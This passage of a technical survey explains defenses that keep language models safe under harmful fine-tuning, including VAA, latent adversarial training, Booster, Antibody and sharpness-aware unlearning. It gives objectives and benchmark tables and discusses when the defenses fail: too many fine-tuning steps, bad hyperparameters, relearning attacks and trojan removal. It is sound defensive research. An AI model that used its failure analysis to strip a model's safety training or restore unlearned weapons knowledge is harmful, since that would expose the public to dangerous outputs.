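$$f_i(w)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(w)+\lambda\,\ell_i(w+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i=\alpha\,\frac{\nabla\ell_i(w)}{\|\nabla\ell_i(w)\|}$$

The perturbation is computed as in SAM, using examples from one group at a time, and α limits its size. λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and later learns to keep them when its weights change.

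Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which the larger group dominates. VAA minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worse, an approach known as group distributionally robust optimization. A sampler holds a probability q_i for each group and draws one group per step. It then updates that group's probability and rescales so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i\exp\!\Big(\eta_q\,\frac{f_i}{q_i}\Big)$$

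If both groups start with a probability of 0.5 and η_q is 0.1, drawing the vulnerable group with a loss of 2 multiplies its weight by e^0.4, or about 1.49. Rescaling then brings its probability to 0.60. Dividing by q_i makes the updates larger for groups the sampler rarely draws, which compensates for how seldom they are updated.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama2-7B, changing all the weights in both stages. With 10% harmful data, the harmful scores were:

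| Method | Film reviews | News articles | Math problems | General instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32.9% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Vaccine | 27.7% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Booster | 25.9% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| VAA | 20.0% | 21.1% | 31.1% | 27.1% | 24.8% |

VAA did this without losing accuracy on the users' tasks, averaging 56.8% against 56.2% for SFT. The math results are a poor test of whether accuracy held up, since no method solved more than 8.6% of the problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, VAA scored 22.1% after five epochs and SFT scored 33.1%. The grouping in that experiment came from Llama2, which suggests that different models tend to lose the same refusals.

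As with Vaccine, most of VAA's advantage over SFT was present without any harmful data. On film reviews with no harmful examples, VAA scored 12.4% and SFT 23.1%. With 20% harmful data, the scores were 25.3% and 38.8%, so about four-fifths of that lead was already present with clean data. Preventing harm from innocent fine-tuning is useful to a provider, because most customers are innocent, but it is different from resisting an attack.

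Without the grouping, the harmful score on film reviews was 26.4%, so perturbing the weights and balancing the groups each seem to account for about half of the 12.9-point improvement over SFT. The version without grouping is close to plain SAM and scored about the same as Vaccine, so the choice between perturbing weights and perturbing embeddings made little difference, at least in this setup. Training on the vulnerable group alone gave 29.3%, and fixed sampling that favored the smaller group gave 28.6%, both worse than ignoring the groups. The benefit of grouping seems to depend on adjusting the balance during training. Randomly swapping 10% of the examples between groups raised the score only to 21.1%.

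Chen and colleagues report that VAA takes 1.5 times as much computation as SFT, compared with 2 times for Vaccine, because VAA perturbs only some of the early steps. This figure seems to leave out the trial fine-tuning that forms the groups. They acknowledge that VAA doesn't fully prevent the loss of alignment, and its score on film reviews rose from 14.6% after one epoch of fine-tuning to 20.0% after five.

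### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also perturbs a model's internal vectors. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix faults that developers don't know about and have no examples of, such as unfamiliar attacks on the input or trojans (hidden triggers planted through the training data). The paper's stated threat model excludes attackers with access to the internal vectors. LAT perturbs these vectors to simulate the effect of unforeseen inputs, whereas Vaccine does so to simulate the effect of a change to the weights.

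Their method splits the network at one layer into a first part f and a second part g, and trains it on

$$\min_w\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

*Vaccine* describes LAT's optimization problem as exactly its own, but the two differ as written. LAT gives each example its own perturbation at a single layer and searches for it with several steps of PGD. Vaccine's objective has one set of shifts for the whole dataset, spread over all the layers, and the method finds them in one step.

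Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with LAT or ordinary adversarial training, at many settings. On ImageNet, they compared the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. By that measure, LAT's improvement was 68% larger than adversarial training's, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by an image patch. For trojans triggered by natural features, it was only 1.5% larger, and in text classification the differences were about 1%.

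Casper and colleagues also tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat forget undesirable text. With BeaverTails data, LAT was better than adversarial training at removing the harmful text but worse at removing the trojans. With another dataset, LAT was better at removing the trojans. Some settings of both methods made the trojans more entrenched. They found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

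None of these experiments fine-tuned the model on harmful data after LAT, so they don't show whether its effects would survive such an attack. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version of LAT, where the perturbation pushes the model towards a particular harmful behavior instead of simply raising the loss.

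## Booster: slowing what a harmful training step can achieve

Vaccine and VAA train a model to keep giving safe answers while its embeddings or weights shift. Booster instead tries to slow the learning of harmful answers. During alignment, it simulates one training step on harmful data and adds a penalty for how far that step lowers the harmful loss. Huang and colleagues released the method in 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. In their main test, on Llama2-7B with 10% harmful data, Booster reduced the harmful score after fine-tuning from 33.7% to 8.3%. Longer fine-tuning removed much of this protection.

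### Harmful perturbation

Huang and colleagues call a training step along the gradient of harmful data a harmful perturbation. To measure its effect, they fine-tuned an aligned Llama2-7B on film reviews alone or on harmful examples alone. Training on the reviews slightly raised the harmful loss and hardly changed the harmful score. Training on the harmful examples quickly lowered the harmful loss, and the harmful score rose with more steps.

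Booster concludes that harmful perturbation is the root cause of broken alignment. This is close to true by definition for an attack made of harmful examples, and it doesn't cover the damage that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. But it gives the defender something to measure and reduce, which is the speed at which the harmful loss falls.

### The objective and the three gradients

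Let f be the alignment loss and h the harmful loss. Booster solves

$$\min_w\ f(w)+\lambda\Big(h(w)-h\big(w-\alpha\hat g\big)\Big),\qquad \hat g=\frac{g}{\|g\|},\quad g=\nabla h(w)$$

The step size α is the perturbation budget, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each training step takes three passes through the model:

1. Compute the gradient of f on a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers.
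2. Compute g, the gradient of h, on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers.
3. Move the weights to w′ = w − αĝ and compute the gradient of h there, on the same harmful batch.

Booster then returns to w and combines the three gradients:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\Big(\nabla f(w)+\lambda\big(\nabla h(w)-\nabla h(w')\big)\Big)$$

This is a simplification, because w′ itself depends on w. The exact derivative contains one more term, which involves the Hessian H of the harmful loss, and Huang and colleagues leave it out to save computation. To leading order, the missing term is

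$$-\lambda\,\frac{\alpha^2}{\|g\|}\,H\,(I-\hat g\hat g^{\top})\,H\hat g$$

The term that Booster drops, like the one that SAM drops, is proportional in size to the square of the budget and inversely proportional to the length of the gradient. Booster tries to shorten that gradient, so its approximation can get worse as the method succeeds.

An obvious alternative is to maximize the harmful loss after the simulated step. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the harmful loss exploded and the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word. Penalizing the difference between two values of h was more stable. (TAR, a defense developed at about the same time, does aim for a high loss after a simulated attack, but it adds a separate loss to preserve general ability.)

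### A penalty on the size of the harmful gradient

A second-order Taylor expansion shows what the penalty measures:

$$h(w-\alpha\hat g)\approx h(w)-\alpha\,g\cdot\hat g+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\hat g^{\top}H\hat g$$

Since g·ĝ = ‖g‖, the fall in harmful loss is

$$h(w)-h(w-\alpha\hat g)\approx\alpha\|g\|-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\hat g^{\top}H\hat g$$

For small α the first term dominates, so Booster mainly penalizes the length of the harmful gradient. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives the same first-order term for a later defense. The simplified update also agrees with this term, because ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) is approximately αHĝ, which is α times the gradient of ‖g‖.

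The second term lowers the penalty where the harmful loss curves upward along the attacker's direction, because a step of length α then partly overshoots. An attacker could avoid the overshoot by taking smaller steps, so a small gradient protects the model more reliably than upward curvature does.

SAM also penalizes the length of a gradient, but applying it to the alignment loss f would approximately minimize f + ρ‖∇f‖, which keeps the loss on safe answers low near the current weights. By the end of alignment, f is close to zero and its gradient is usually small, while the gradient of the harmful loss h can still be large. Applying SAM to h would be worse, because SAM minimizes the loss itself and would teach the model to give harmful answers, whereas Booster penalizes only the fall in h, not its level.

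The earlier two-weight example shows how this works. The gradient is (3, 4), the budget is 0.1, and the loss curves only along the first weight, with a second derivative of 20. The direction ĝ is (0.6, 0.8), so ĝᵀHĝ = 20 × 0.6² = 7.2, and a harmful step lowers the loss by

$$0.1\times5-\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times7.2=0.464$$

After that step, the harmful gradient is (1.8, 4), so the difference between the two gradients is (1.2, 0). If we ignore the alignment loss, Booster with λ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the first weight by 0.06. The harmful gradient at the new weights has length 4.39 instead of 5, and an attacker's next step lowers the loss by only 0.422.

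### Flat because it is high, or flat because it is low

In the example, lowering the first weight by 0.06 also has the unwelcome effect of reducing the harmful loss by 0.144. Booster has shortened the gradient by moving the model toward the harmful answers, and only the alignment loss opposes that movement.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. The harmful loss rose from 1.582 to 3.920 during alignment with SFT but only to 1.736 with Booster, although both models learned the safe answers almost perfectly. A loss of 3.920 corresponds to a typical probability of 2% for each next word of the harmful answers, and 1.736 to 18%. Huang and colleagues call this a strange phenomenon and suspect that the penalty changes how learning the safe answers affects the harmful ones. Part of the explanation may be simply that cross-entropy has a larger gradient on a word's score when the model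 gives that word a low probability. Lowering the probability of the harmful answers to 2% therefore tends to leave a steep gradient for harmful training to follow.

Booster's aligned model starts with a lower loss on harmful answers than the SFT model, but that loss falls more slowly during fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning with 10% harmful data, the SFT model had the lower harmful loss.

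A short gradient can mean either that the model is on a high plateau or that it has nearly learned the harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition that helps to separate the two. If the harmful loss curves upward in every direction, with a second derivative of at least σ, then

$$h(w)-h_{\min}\le\frac{\|g\|^2}{2\sigma}$$

With ‖g‖ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, so the attacker can barely lower it further. With σ = 0.001, the loss could still be 5 above its minimum. The loss can therefore be high while the gradient is short only if the curvature is very small in some direction, and their method tries both to shorten the gradient and to make the curvature more uneven. Language models don't satisfy the assumption about curvature, so this argument is only a guide.

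The bound on an attacker's progress also depends on the size of the gradient at every step of the attack. Booster reduces the gradient's size at the aligned weights and a small distance beyond them. If the gradient grows again further along the attacker's path, Booster stops protecting the model from that point.

### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues aligned the model for 20 epochs on 5,000 safe examples, with another 5,000 harmful examples for the simulated steps, and set λ to 5 and α to 0.1. They then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews. Both stages used rank-32 LoRA. These were the harmful scores:

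| Harmful share of user data | SFT | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Booster had no safety advantage with clean data, so its lead under attack comes from resisting the harmful data. Its accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 92% and 94%. With clean data it was 92.9%, compared with 81.5% for SFT. Huang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model had overfitted and was refusing some harmless requests.

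Keeping the harmful share at 10% and adding more data weakened every method:

| Fine-tuning examples | SFT | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

At 2,500 examples, Booster still beats SFT by 24 points, but the model gives harmful answers to half of the harmful prompts. The number of harmful examples only partly explains this. Booster scored 25.5% when 200 of 1,000 examples were harmful and 33.6% when 200 of 2,000 were. The second run used the same harmful data but had twice as many training steps.

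Booster's simulated step is short compared with a full fine-tuning run. The optimizer, a version of Adam, changes each trained number by at most roughly the learning rate, 0.00001. If LoRA trains two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, it trains about 17 million numbers, and one fine-tuning step has a length of up to 0.00001 × √17,000,000 ≈ 0.04. Booster's simulated step, with an α of 0.1, would then be as long as two or three such steps, while a run on 2,500 examples takes 5,000 steps.

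The gains also depended on the user's task. On news articles, Booster cut the harmful score from 30.7% to 7.1%. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, which involved 7,000 steps, the score was 36.7% with Booster, only slightly below the 40.7% with SFT. On math problems with 10% harmful data, Booster scored 9.5%, hardly better than Vaccine's 10.5%, and with 2,000 examples Vaccine's 36.9% was slightly better than Booster's 38.5%. Results on other models were stronger. After fine-tuning on film reviews, Gemma2-9B scored 11.2% with Booster and 64.3% with SFT, while Qwen2-7B scored 1.6% with Booster and 25.5% with SFT.

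*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing defenses, includes its own version of Booster. It applies a LoRA attack to Llama-2-7B and uses StrongREJECT to rate how harmful the model's answers are, from 0 to 1. The score after the attack was 0.03 with Booster and 0.18 without. This confirms that others can reproduce the effect, though the test was fairly easy because the attack got the undefended model only to 0.18.

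### Settings that make the model worse

A badly chosen λ or α can do more harm than having no defense. With 10% harmful data, Huang and colleagues got these scores, including the default settings:

| λ, with α = 0.1 | Harmful score | α, with λ = 5 | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 0 | 31.8% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 0.01 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 5.2% | 0.1 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 23.4% | 0.5 | 72.4% |
| 100 | 77.2% | 1 | 78.0% |

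They suggest that a large α no longer imitates a real fine-tuning step and makes training unstable. The update rule suggests another risk, because it contains λ∇h(w), which on its own would train the model on harmful answers, at five times the weight of the alignment gradient. ∇h(w′) almost cancels this term when α is small, but when α is large the two gradients may have little in common, and the update may then train the model on harmful answers.

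*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists this sensitivity as a weakness of Booster. A grid search in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) selected α = 0.02 and λ = 10, a smaller step and a heavier penalty than the defaults. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best values also vary with the user's task. This is awkward for a provider, who has to choose the values before any user arrives.

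The number of harmful examples available for the simulated steps has an even sharper effect:

| Harmful examples used in alignment | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 65.9% | 61.0% | 54.0% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Booster works with fifty harmful examples, but with twenty it leaves the model much worse off than SFT does. Huang and colleagues say that too few examples can't approximate the harmful perturbation, which would explain why the defense fails to help but not why it does damage. The model may be memorizing the examples. Alignment takes 10,000 steps, so the model sees each of the twenty examples thousands of times and can shrink their gradients by learning the harmful answers. The harmful loss for these runs would settle the question, but the published results don't include it.

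The last entry is 4.0%, while the main test gave 8.3% with apparently the same settings. The results are noisy enough that differences of a few points between versions of Booster mean little.

### Cost and combinations

The extra passes roughly triple the time alignment takes. On Llama2-7B, alignment took 1.86 hours with Booster, 1.06 with Vaccine and 0.54 with SFT, and peak memory rose from 49.3 GB to 57.9 GB. Booster adds no time or memory to fine-tuning. It did little damage to the aligned model's general ability. Before fine-tuning, Gemma2-9B solved 13.4% of the math problems with Booster, 13.8% with SFT and 9.5% with Vaccine.

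Vaccine and Booster are easy to combine because Vaccine perturbs embeddings on safe examples, while Booster perturbs weights using harmful ones. Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary alignment gradient in Booster's update with Vaccine's, which requires a fourth pass. They tested the combination with only 500 alignment examples. Averaged over five sizes of user dataset, the harmful score was 62.1% for Vaccine, 45.1% for Booster and 41.2% for both together. With 2,500 user examples, even the combination scored 68.7%.

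A provider can reduce harmful answers much further by also defending the fine-tuning stage. Lisa, an earlier method from the same group, alternates between training on the user's data and training on safe answers, and penalizes moving the weights too far between the two. When models were fine-tuned on math problems mixed with 5% to 20% harmful data, the share of harmful answers averaged 11.5% with Booster alone, 10.4% with Lisa alone, and 1.9% with both. Accuracy on the math problems fell from 18.1% with Booster alone to 13.8% with both.

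### Why the scores in the Vaccine paper are higher

At a 10% harmful share, *Vaccine* reports a harmful score of 48.2% for its method on film reviews, while the Booster experiments give the same method 28.3%. Setting Booster's 8.3% against the 48.2% would make it look twice as good as it is, because almost everything else about the two experiments differs:

| | Vaccine experiments | Booster experiments |
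|---|---|---|
| Alignment examples | 2,000 | 5,000, from an enriched dataset |
| Alignment epochs and learning rate | 50, at 0.001 | 20, at 0.0005 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 32 |
| Batch size | 5 | 10 |
| Test prompts | 500 | 1,000 |
| SFT score after clean fine-tuning | 48.6% | 1.3% |

The last row matters most, because weak alignment raised every score in the Vaccine experiments. The smaller batches also meant that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 4,000 steps instead of 2,000. The only fair comparison is the 20-point difference between Booster and Vaccine in the Booster experiments.

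Even that comparison may be flawed. Huang and colleagues say that their simulated steps used different harmful examples from the attack, but *Antibody* reports that the alignment, attack and test sets in this line of work shared some material. Its own experiments keep the three sets separate and average most results over three runs. Booster still did well in them, scoring 14.3% on film reviews with 20% harmful data, against 36.3% for SFT and 44.2% for Vaccine. The improvement with Booster was smaller on Gemma-2-9B, from 40.8% to 28.5%.

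### Antibody: flatness before fine-tuning, reweighting during it

*Antibody* describes a defense for fine-tuning services that acts at both stages. For alignment, it defines the sharpness of the harmful loss as the most that the loss can fall within a distance ρ:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(w)=h(w)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}h(w+\delta)$$

SAM's sharpness measures the largest rise in a loss, whereas this measures the largest fall. Antibody estimates the minimum with one normalized gradient step, which gives exactly Booster's penalty. The difference is in λ, which it recalculates at every step. With a as the gradient of the alignment loss and s as the gradient of the sharpness, the rule used in the experiments reduces to

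$$\lambda_t=\max\left(0,\ 5-\frac{s\cdot a}{\|s\|^2}\right)$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, λ is 5, Booster's default. If s = (1, 0) and a = (2, 1), the alignment step alone reduces the sharpness, and λ drops to 3. If a = (−2, 1) instead, the alignment step alone increases the sharpness, and λ rises to 7. The combined step reduces the sharpness at the same rate in both cases.

Measurements at the start of fine-tuning support the gradient-size explanation. After Antibody's alignment, harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones. After SFT, the harmful gradients remained large relative to the harmless ones. But small gradients still add up over many steps, so Antibody also changes how the provider trains on the user's data. For each prompt x with the user's answer y, it compares the probability of y with that of a stock refusal r:

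$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(r\mid x)}$$

A softmax over the batch turns these scores into weights. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −3, the weights would be 99.3% and 0.7%. A well-aligned model tends to refuse harmful prompts, so harmful examples get low scores and contribute little to the update. The provider doesn't need to know which examples are harmful, but the method relies on the model still tending to refuse them.

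To preserve that inclination, alignment includes one more loss. Antibody takes a simulated harmful step and trains the model to give stock refusals from the resulting weights. With 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B had these harmful scores:

| Method | Film reviews | News articles | Math problems | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% | 39.5% |
| Lisa | 22.9% | 20.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
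| Booster | 14.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 36.9% |
| Antibody | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 24.2% |

Antibody's accuracy on the first three tasks was close to Booster's or slightly better. General instructions remained difficult, and Lisa was much safer on them. GPT-4 preferred Antibody's answers on these instructions to the reference answers 58.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Booster's.

Adding the parts one at a time on the math problems shows how much of the reduction comes from the fine-tuning stage. The flatness term lowered SFT's score from 23.9% to 13.0%, reweighting lowered it to 4.4%, and the refusal loss lowered it to 1.2%. The 13.0% is puzzling because Booster with a fixed λ scored 9.1% on the same task. In a separate test on news articles, however, the changing λ lowered Booster's score from 15.9% to 9.0%, so the benefit of changing λ on its own is uncertain.

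Someone who downloads the weights can skip the reweighting, which leaves only the two alignment-stage parts. The closest test to this situation added the refusal loss to ordinary Booster. This lowered the score from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 math examples, but raised it from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. Antibody's large advantage therefore applies only when a provider controls the fine-tuning.

For a provider, the fairest comparison is between Antibody and Booster combined with Lisa, since that combination also acts at both stages. Averaged over film reviews, news articles and math problems, Antibody scored 1.3% on Llama-2-7B and the combination scored 1.8% (lower is better). On Gemma-2-9B the combination did better, at 2.7% against 4.7%. Antibody improves on Booster alone, but not clearly on the combination, which a provider could already assemble.

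Antibody needs less alignment data than Booster. With 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful examples instead of about 5,000 of each, the average score over the same three tasks was 6.4% for Antibody and 39.3% for Booster. Booster seems to need mainly more safe examples, since 50 harmful ones were enough when it had 5,000 safe ones.

Antibody's score stayed below 10% as fine-tuning increased from 10 to 100 epochs, while Booster's climbed steeply. Antibody began to fail when the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the usual value, but a provider can forbid rates that high. Antibody's alignment stage took 5.8 hours, compared with 5.1 for Booster and 1.0 for SFT on the same hardware. Its reweighting also raised the time for each customer's job from 0.26 to 0.46 hours, which the provider pays for.

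### VaccineBooster: perturbing embeddings and weights together

VaccineBooster, the hybrid that Akram and colleagues tested, uses essentially the same combined update that Huang and colleagues had already tried. It uses safe examples to perturb embeddings at the outputs of the attention modules, as Vaccine does, and harmful examples to perturb the trainable weights, as Booster does. It restores the original weights before computing the safe gradient, so the two perturbations never apply at the same time.

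Akram and colleagues suggest that the first perturbation mainly affects how harmful the answers are, and the second mainly affects whether the model refuses. After the attack, a Booster-only model refused 50% of the test prompts, compared with 20% for the hybrid, but its answers had a worse moderation score (0.401, compared with 0.315). Increasing the strength of the embedding perturbation from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, which is consistent with the suggested effect of the first perturbation. Changing λ had no consistent effect on refusals.

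With only ten prompts, the 95% interval around Booster's 50% runs from 24% to 76%, and its lead over the hybrid isn't statistically significant (p = 0.35). Akram and colleagues estimate that they would need about 40 prompts per method to detect a difference of this size. They also scored harm by keywords, which can be badly misleading. A refusal containing words such as "harmful" and "illegal" can score 30, while a dangerous answer without any of the listed words scores 0.

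The choice of λ is a bigger problem for the claim about refusals. VaccineBooster's default is 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than Booster's, and the largest value in the study was 0.1. In the original experiments, a λ of 0.1 lost most of Booster's benefit. At 0.001 the penalty on harmful steps may have had almost no effect, so the Booster-only model could have been close to plain SFT, but the study has no SFT baseline for comparison. The Booster-only model's higher refusal rate, if real, may come from leaving out the embedding perturbation rather than from anything Booster added.

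## Sharpness-aware unlearning: making removed knowledge harder to relearn

Vaccine and Booster protect a model's refusals, but a model that refuses a question may still contain the answer. Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge, such as facts useful for making a biological weapon or the text of a copyrighted novel, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treated this relearning as a worst-case change to the weights and used SAM to train against it. The resulting models resisted relearning better than ordinary unlearned models. Later studies found that the method can destroy a model's general ability, and that its benefit is small under a stricter test.

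### Forgetting, retaining and relearning

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two sets of data. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set stands for everything it should keep. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\min_w\ F(w)+\lambda R(w)$$

The retain loss R is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The forget loss F is low when the model has forgotten.

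The simplest forget loss is the log-probability of the forget text. Minimizing it amounts to gradient ascent on the usual prediction loss. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing long after the text has become improbable, and it can wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It compares the probability π(x) of a text with its probability π₀(x) under the original model:

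$$F(w)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\ln\!\big(1+r^{\beta}\big),\qquad r=\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

For each text, the gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

$$s=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

The multiplier starts at 1. For a 100-word text with β = 0.1, it falls to 0.52 once the probability of each word has dropped by 10%, and to 0.002 once each probability has halved.

In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set, hoping to recover the rest. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) attacked a model that had unlearned a collection of news articles through NPO. A little over 100 fine-tuning steps reversed the unlearning.

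### Relearning as a worst-case weight change

The attacker looks for a weight change δ that lowers a relearning loss. Fan and colleagues assume that this loss is exactly −F, and that δ has length at most ρ. The defender's problem is then

$$\min_w\ \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}F(w+\delta)\Big]+\lambda R(w)$$

The part in brackets is SAM's objective, applied only to the forget loss. The retain loss uses the unperturbed weights because the defender only needs the model to be useful as released.

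Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of F on a batch from the forget set.
2. Move the weights to w + ρg/‖g‖, where the forget text is more likely, and compute the gradient of F there on the same batch.
3. Return to w and compute the gradient of R on a batch from the retain set.
4. Update w with the sum of the second and third gradients, the latter multiplied by λ.

Ordinary unlearning computes two gradients per step, and SAM adds a third, which increases computation by about half. Under the approximation derived for SAM in image classifiers, the gradient in step 2 is close to g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian of the forget loss. The extra term steers training away from weights where the slope steepens in the direction of fastest relearning. This is why Fan and colleagues attribute the method's effect to a smoother forget loss.

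The objective is closely related to Booster's. If F is −h, the negative of the harmful loss, SAM approximately minimizes −h(w) + ρ‖∇h(w)‖. The second term is Booster's penalty, while the first increases the harmful loss. That risks the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw when they maximized the harmful loss. NPO's shrinking multiplier should make collapse less likely, but Yan and colleagues found that it doesn't rule it out.

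### Four other ways to smooth the forget loss

If SAM helps because it smooths the loss, other smoothing methods should also help. Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four of them. The last column shows how much each method adds to the loss in the earlier two-weight example, using perturbations of length 0.1. In that example, the gradient is (3, 4) and the loss curves only along the first weight, with a second derivative of 20.

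| Method | What training minimizes instead of F(w) | Amount added in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | F at the end of one step of length ρ along the gradient | 0.54 |
| Gradient penalty | F(w) + ρ‖g‖ | 0.50 |
| Curvature regularization | F(w) plus γ times the change in the gradient over a short step along it | 1.2γ |
| Randomized smoothing | The average of F(w + u) over random noise u | 0.05 |
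| Weight averaging | F(w) itself, but the final model averages the weights from many steps | 0 |

The gradient penalty is an explicit form of SAM's first-order approximation. Curvature regularization does not penalize a slope that is steep but straight. If the example's second derivative were zero, the curvature penalty would vanish, although a step of length 0.1 could still raise the loss by 0.5. Random noise does not penalize the slope either, because uphill and downhill steps cancel, leaving only the effect of average curvature. Weight averaging adds no penalty. If training moves a weight back and forth between 0.8 and 1.2 across a valley, the average lands at the bottom, near 1.0.

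All of them improved resistance to relearning. This is some evidence for the smoothness explanation. It also weakens the case that a simulated attacker is essential, because weight averaging doesn't use one. The results contrast with those for AWP and Vaccine, where random noise did little at strengths that left the model usable.

### Tests on hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text

Fan and colleagues used two benchmarks, WMDP and MUSE. WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. A model that has forgotten all of this knowledge should score about 25%. MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten news articles or books by asking about their content and checking whether the model can continue passages word for word.

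SAM made NPO consistently harder to reverse on both benchmarks. The strength of the MUSE attacks is hard to judge because *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* gives 75 to 125 relearning examples in its text but 200 to 600 in a figure caption. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) says that NPO with SAM reportedly matches the robustness of TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning runs, while using far less compute.

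The loss of general ability is a more serious concern. Yan and colleagues ran NPO with SAM on the MUSE books and tracked how well the model answered questions about the retain set. Its score eventually dropped to nearly zero, as it also did with gradient ascent. A developer could avoid this by stopping training earlier. However, the model's utility score also collapsed during a relearning attack, falling from 32.8 to 8.7 in 50 steps. This would stop an attacker who wants a capable model from getting one, but it would also break the model for an honest customer whose data overlaps with the forget set.

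*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, doesn't fully capture how much NPO-type methods over-forget. A model can still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible answer, so the paper recommends adding questions with free-form answers.

### Evidence from models that process images

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a different unwanted behavior. Models that describe photographs often mention objects that aren't there. An earlier unlearning method, EFUF, trains against phrases that mention these objects while preserving accurate descriptions. Fang and colleagues' method, SARE, adds a SAM perturbation to the unlearning loss only, as in the objective above, and evaluates the two preservation losses at the original model weights.

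They then tried to bring the hallucinations back by fine-tuning on 60 to 140 relearning examples, by LoRA fine-tuning and by adversarial prompting. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention a nonexistent object. Before unlearning, this percentage was 49.4% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl-7B.

| Condition | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
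| After unlearning | 41.8% | 34.4% | 43.6% | 37.3% |
| Relearning, 60 examples | 45.8% | 34.6% | 50.5% | 42.3% |
| Relearning, 100 examples | 46.5% | 35.4% | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Relearning, 140 examples | 48.9% | 34.6% | 59.1% | 45.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 48.2% | 37.9% | 58.6% | 47.2% |
| Adversarial prompts | 50.5% | 39.9% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

On LLaVA, the attack's 140 examples undid almost all of EFUF's unlearning but had practically no effect on SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, the attack raised SARE's rate by 8.5 points and EFUF's by 15.5. About half of SARE's final lead on each model existed before the attack, so SAM seems to make unlearning more effective as well as more durable.

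Human judgments of the captions are less favorable to SARE. After LoRA fine-tuning of mPLUG-Owl, the share of captions that people marked as hallucinated rose from 46% to 52% with EFUF and from 38% to 46% with SARE. SARE still had the lower share, but its increase was larger (8 percentage points versus 6).

In image classification, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a smaller effect. The paper retrained unlearned ResNet-50 networks on the whole forget set for one epoch and measured how much accuracy on those images rose, in six settings for each unlearning method. With plain gradient ascent on the forget set, adding adaptive SAM reduced the rise by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points in five settings and increased it by 0.2 in the sixth. With random relabeling, which assigns random labels to the forget images, adding adaptive SAM reduced the rise by 0.9 to 1.5 points in all six.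 The rises without SAM were between 7 and 15 points, so most of the relearning still happened.

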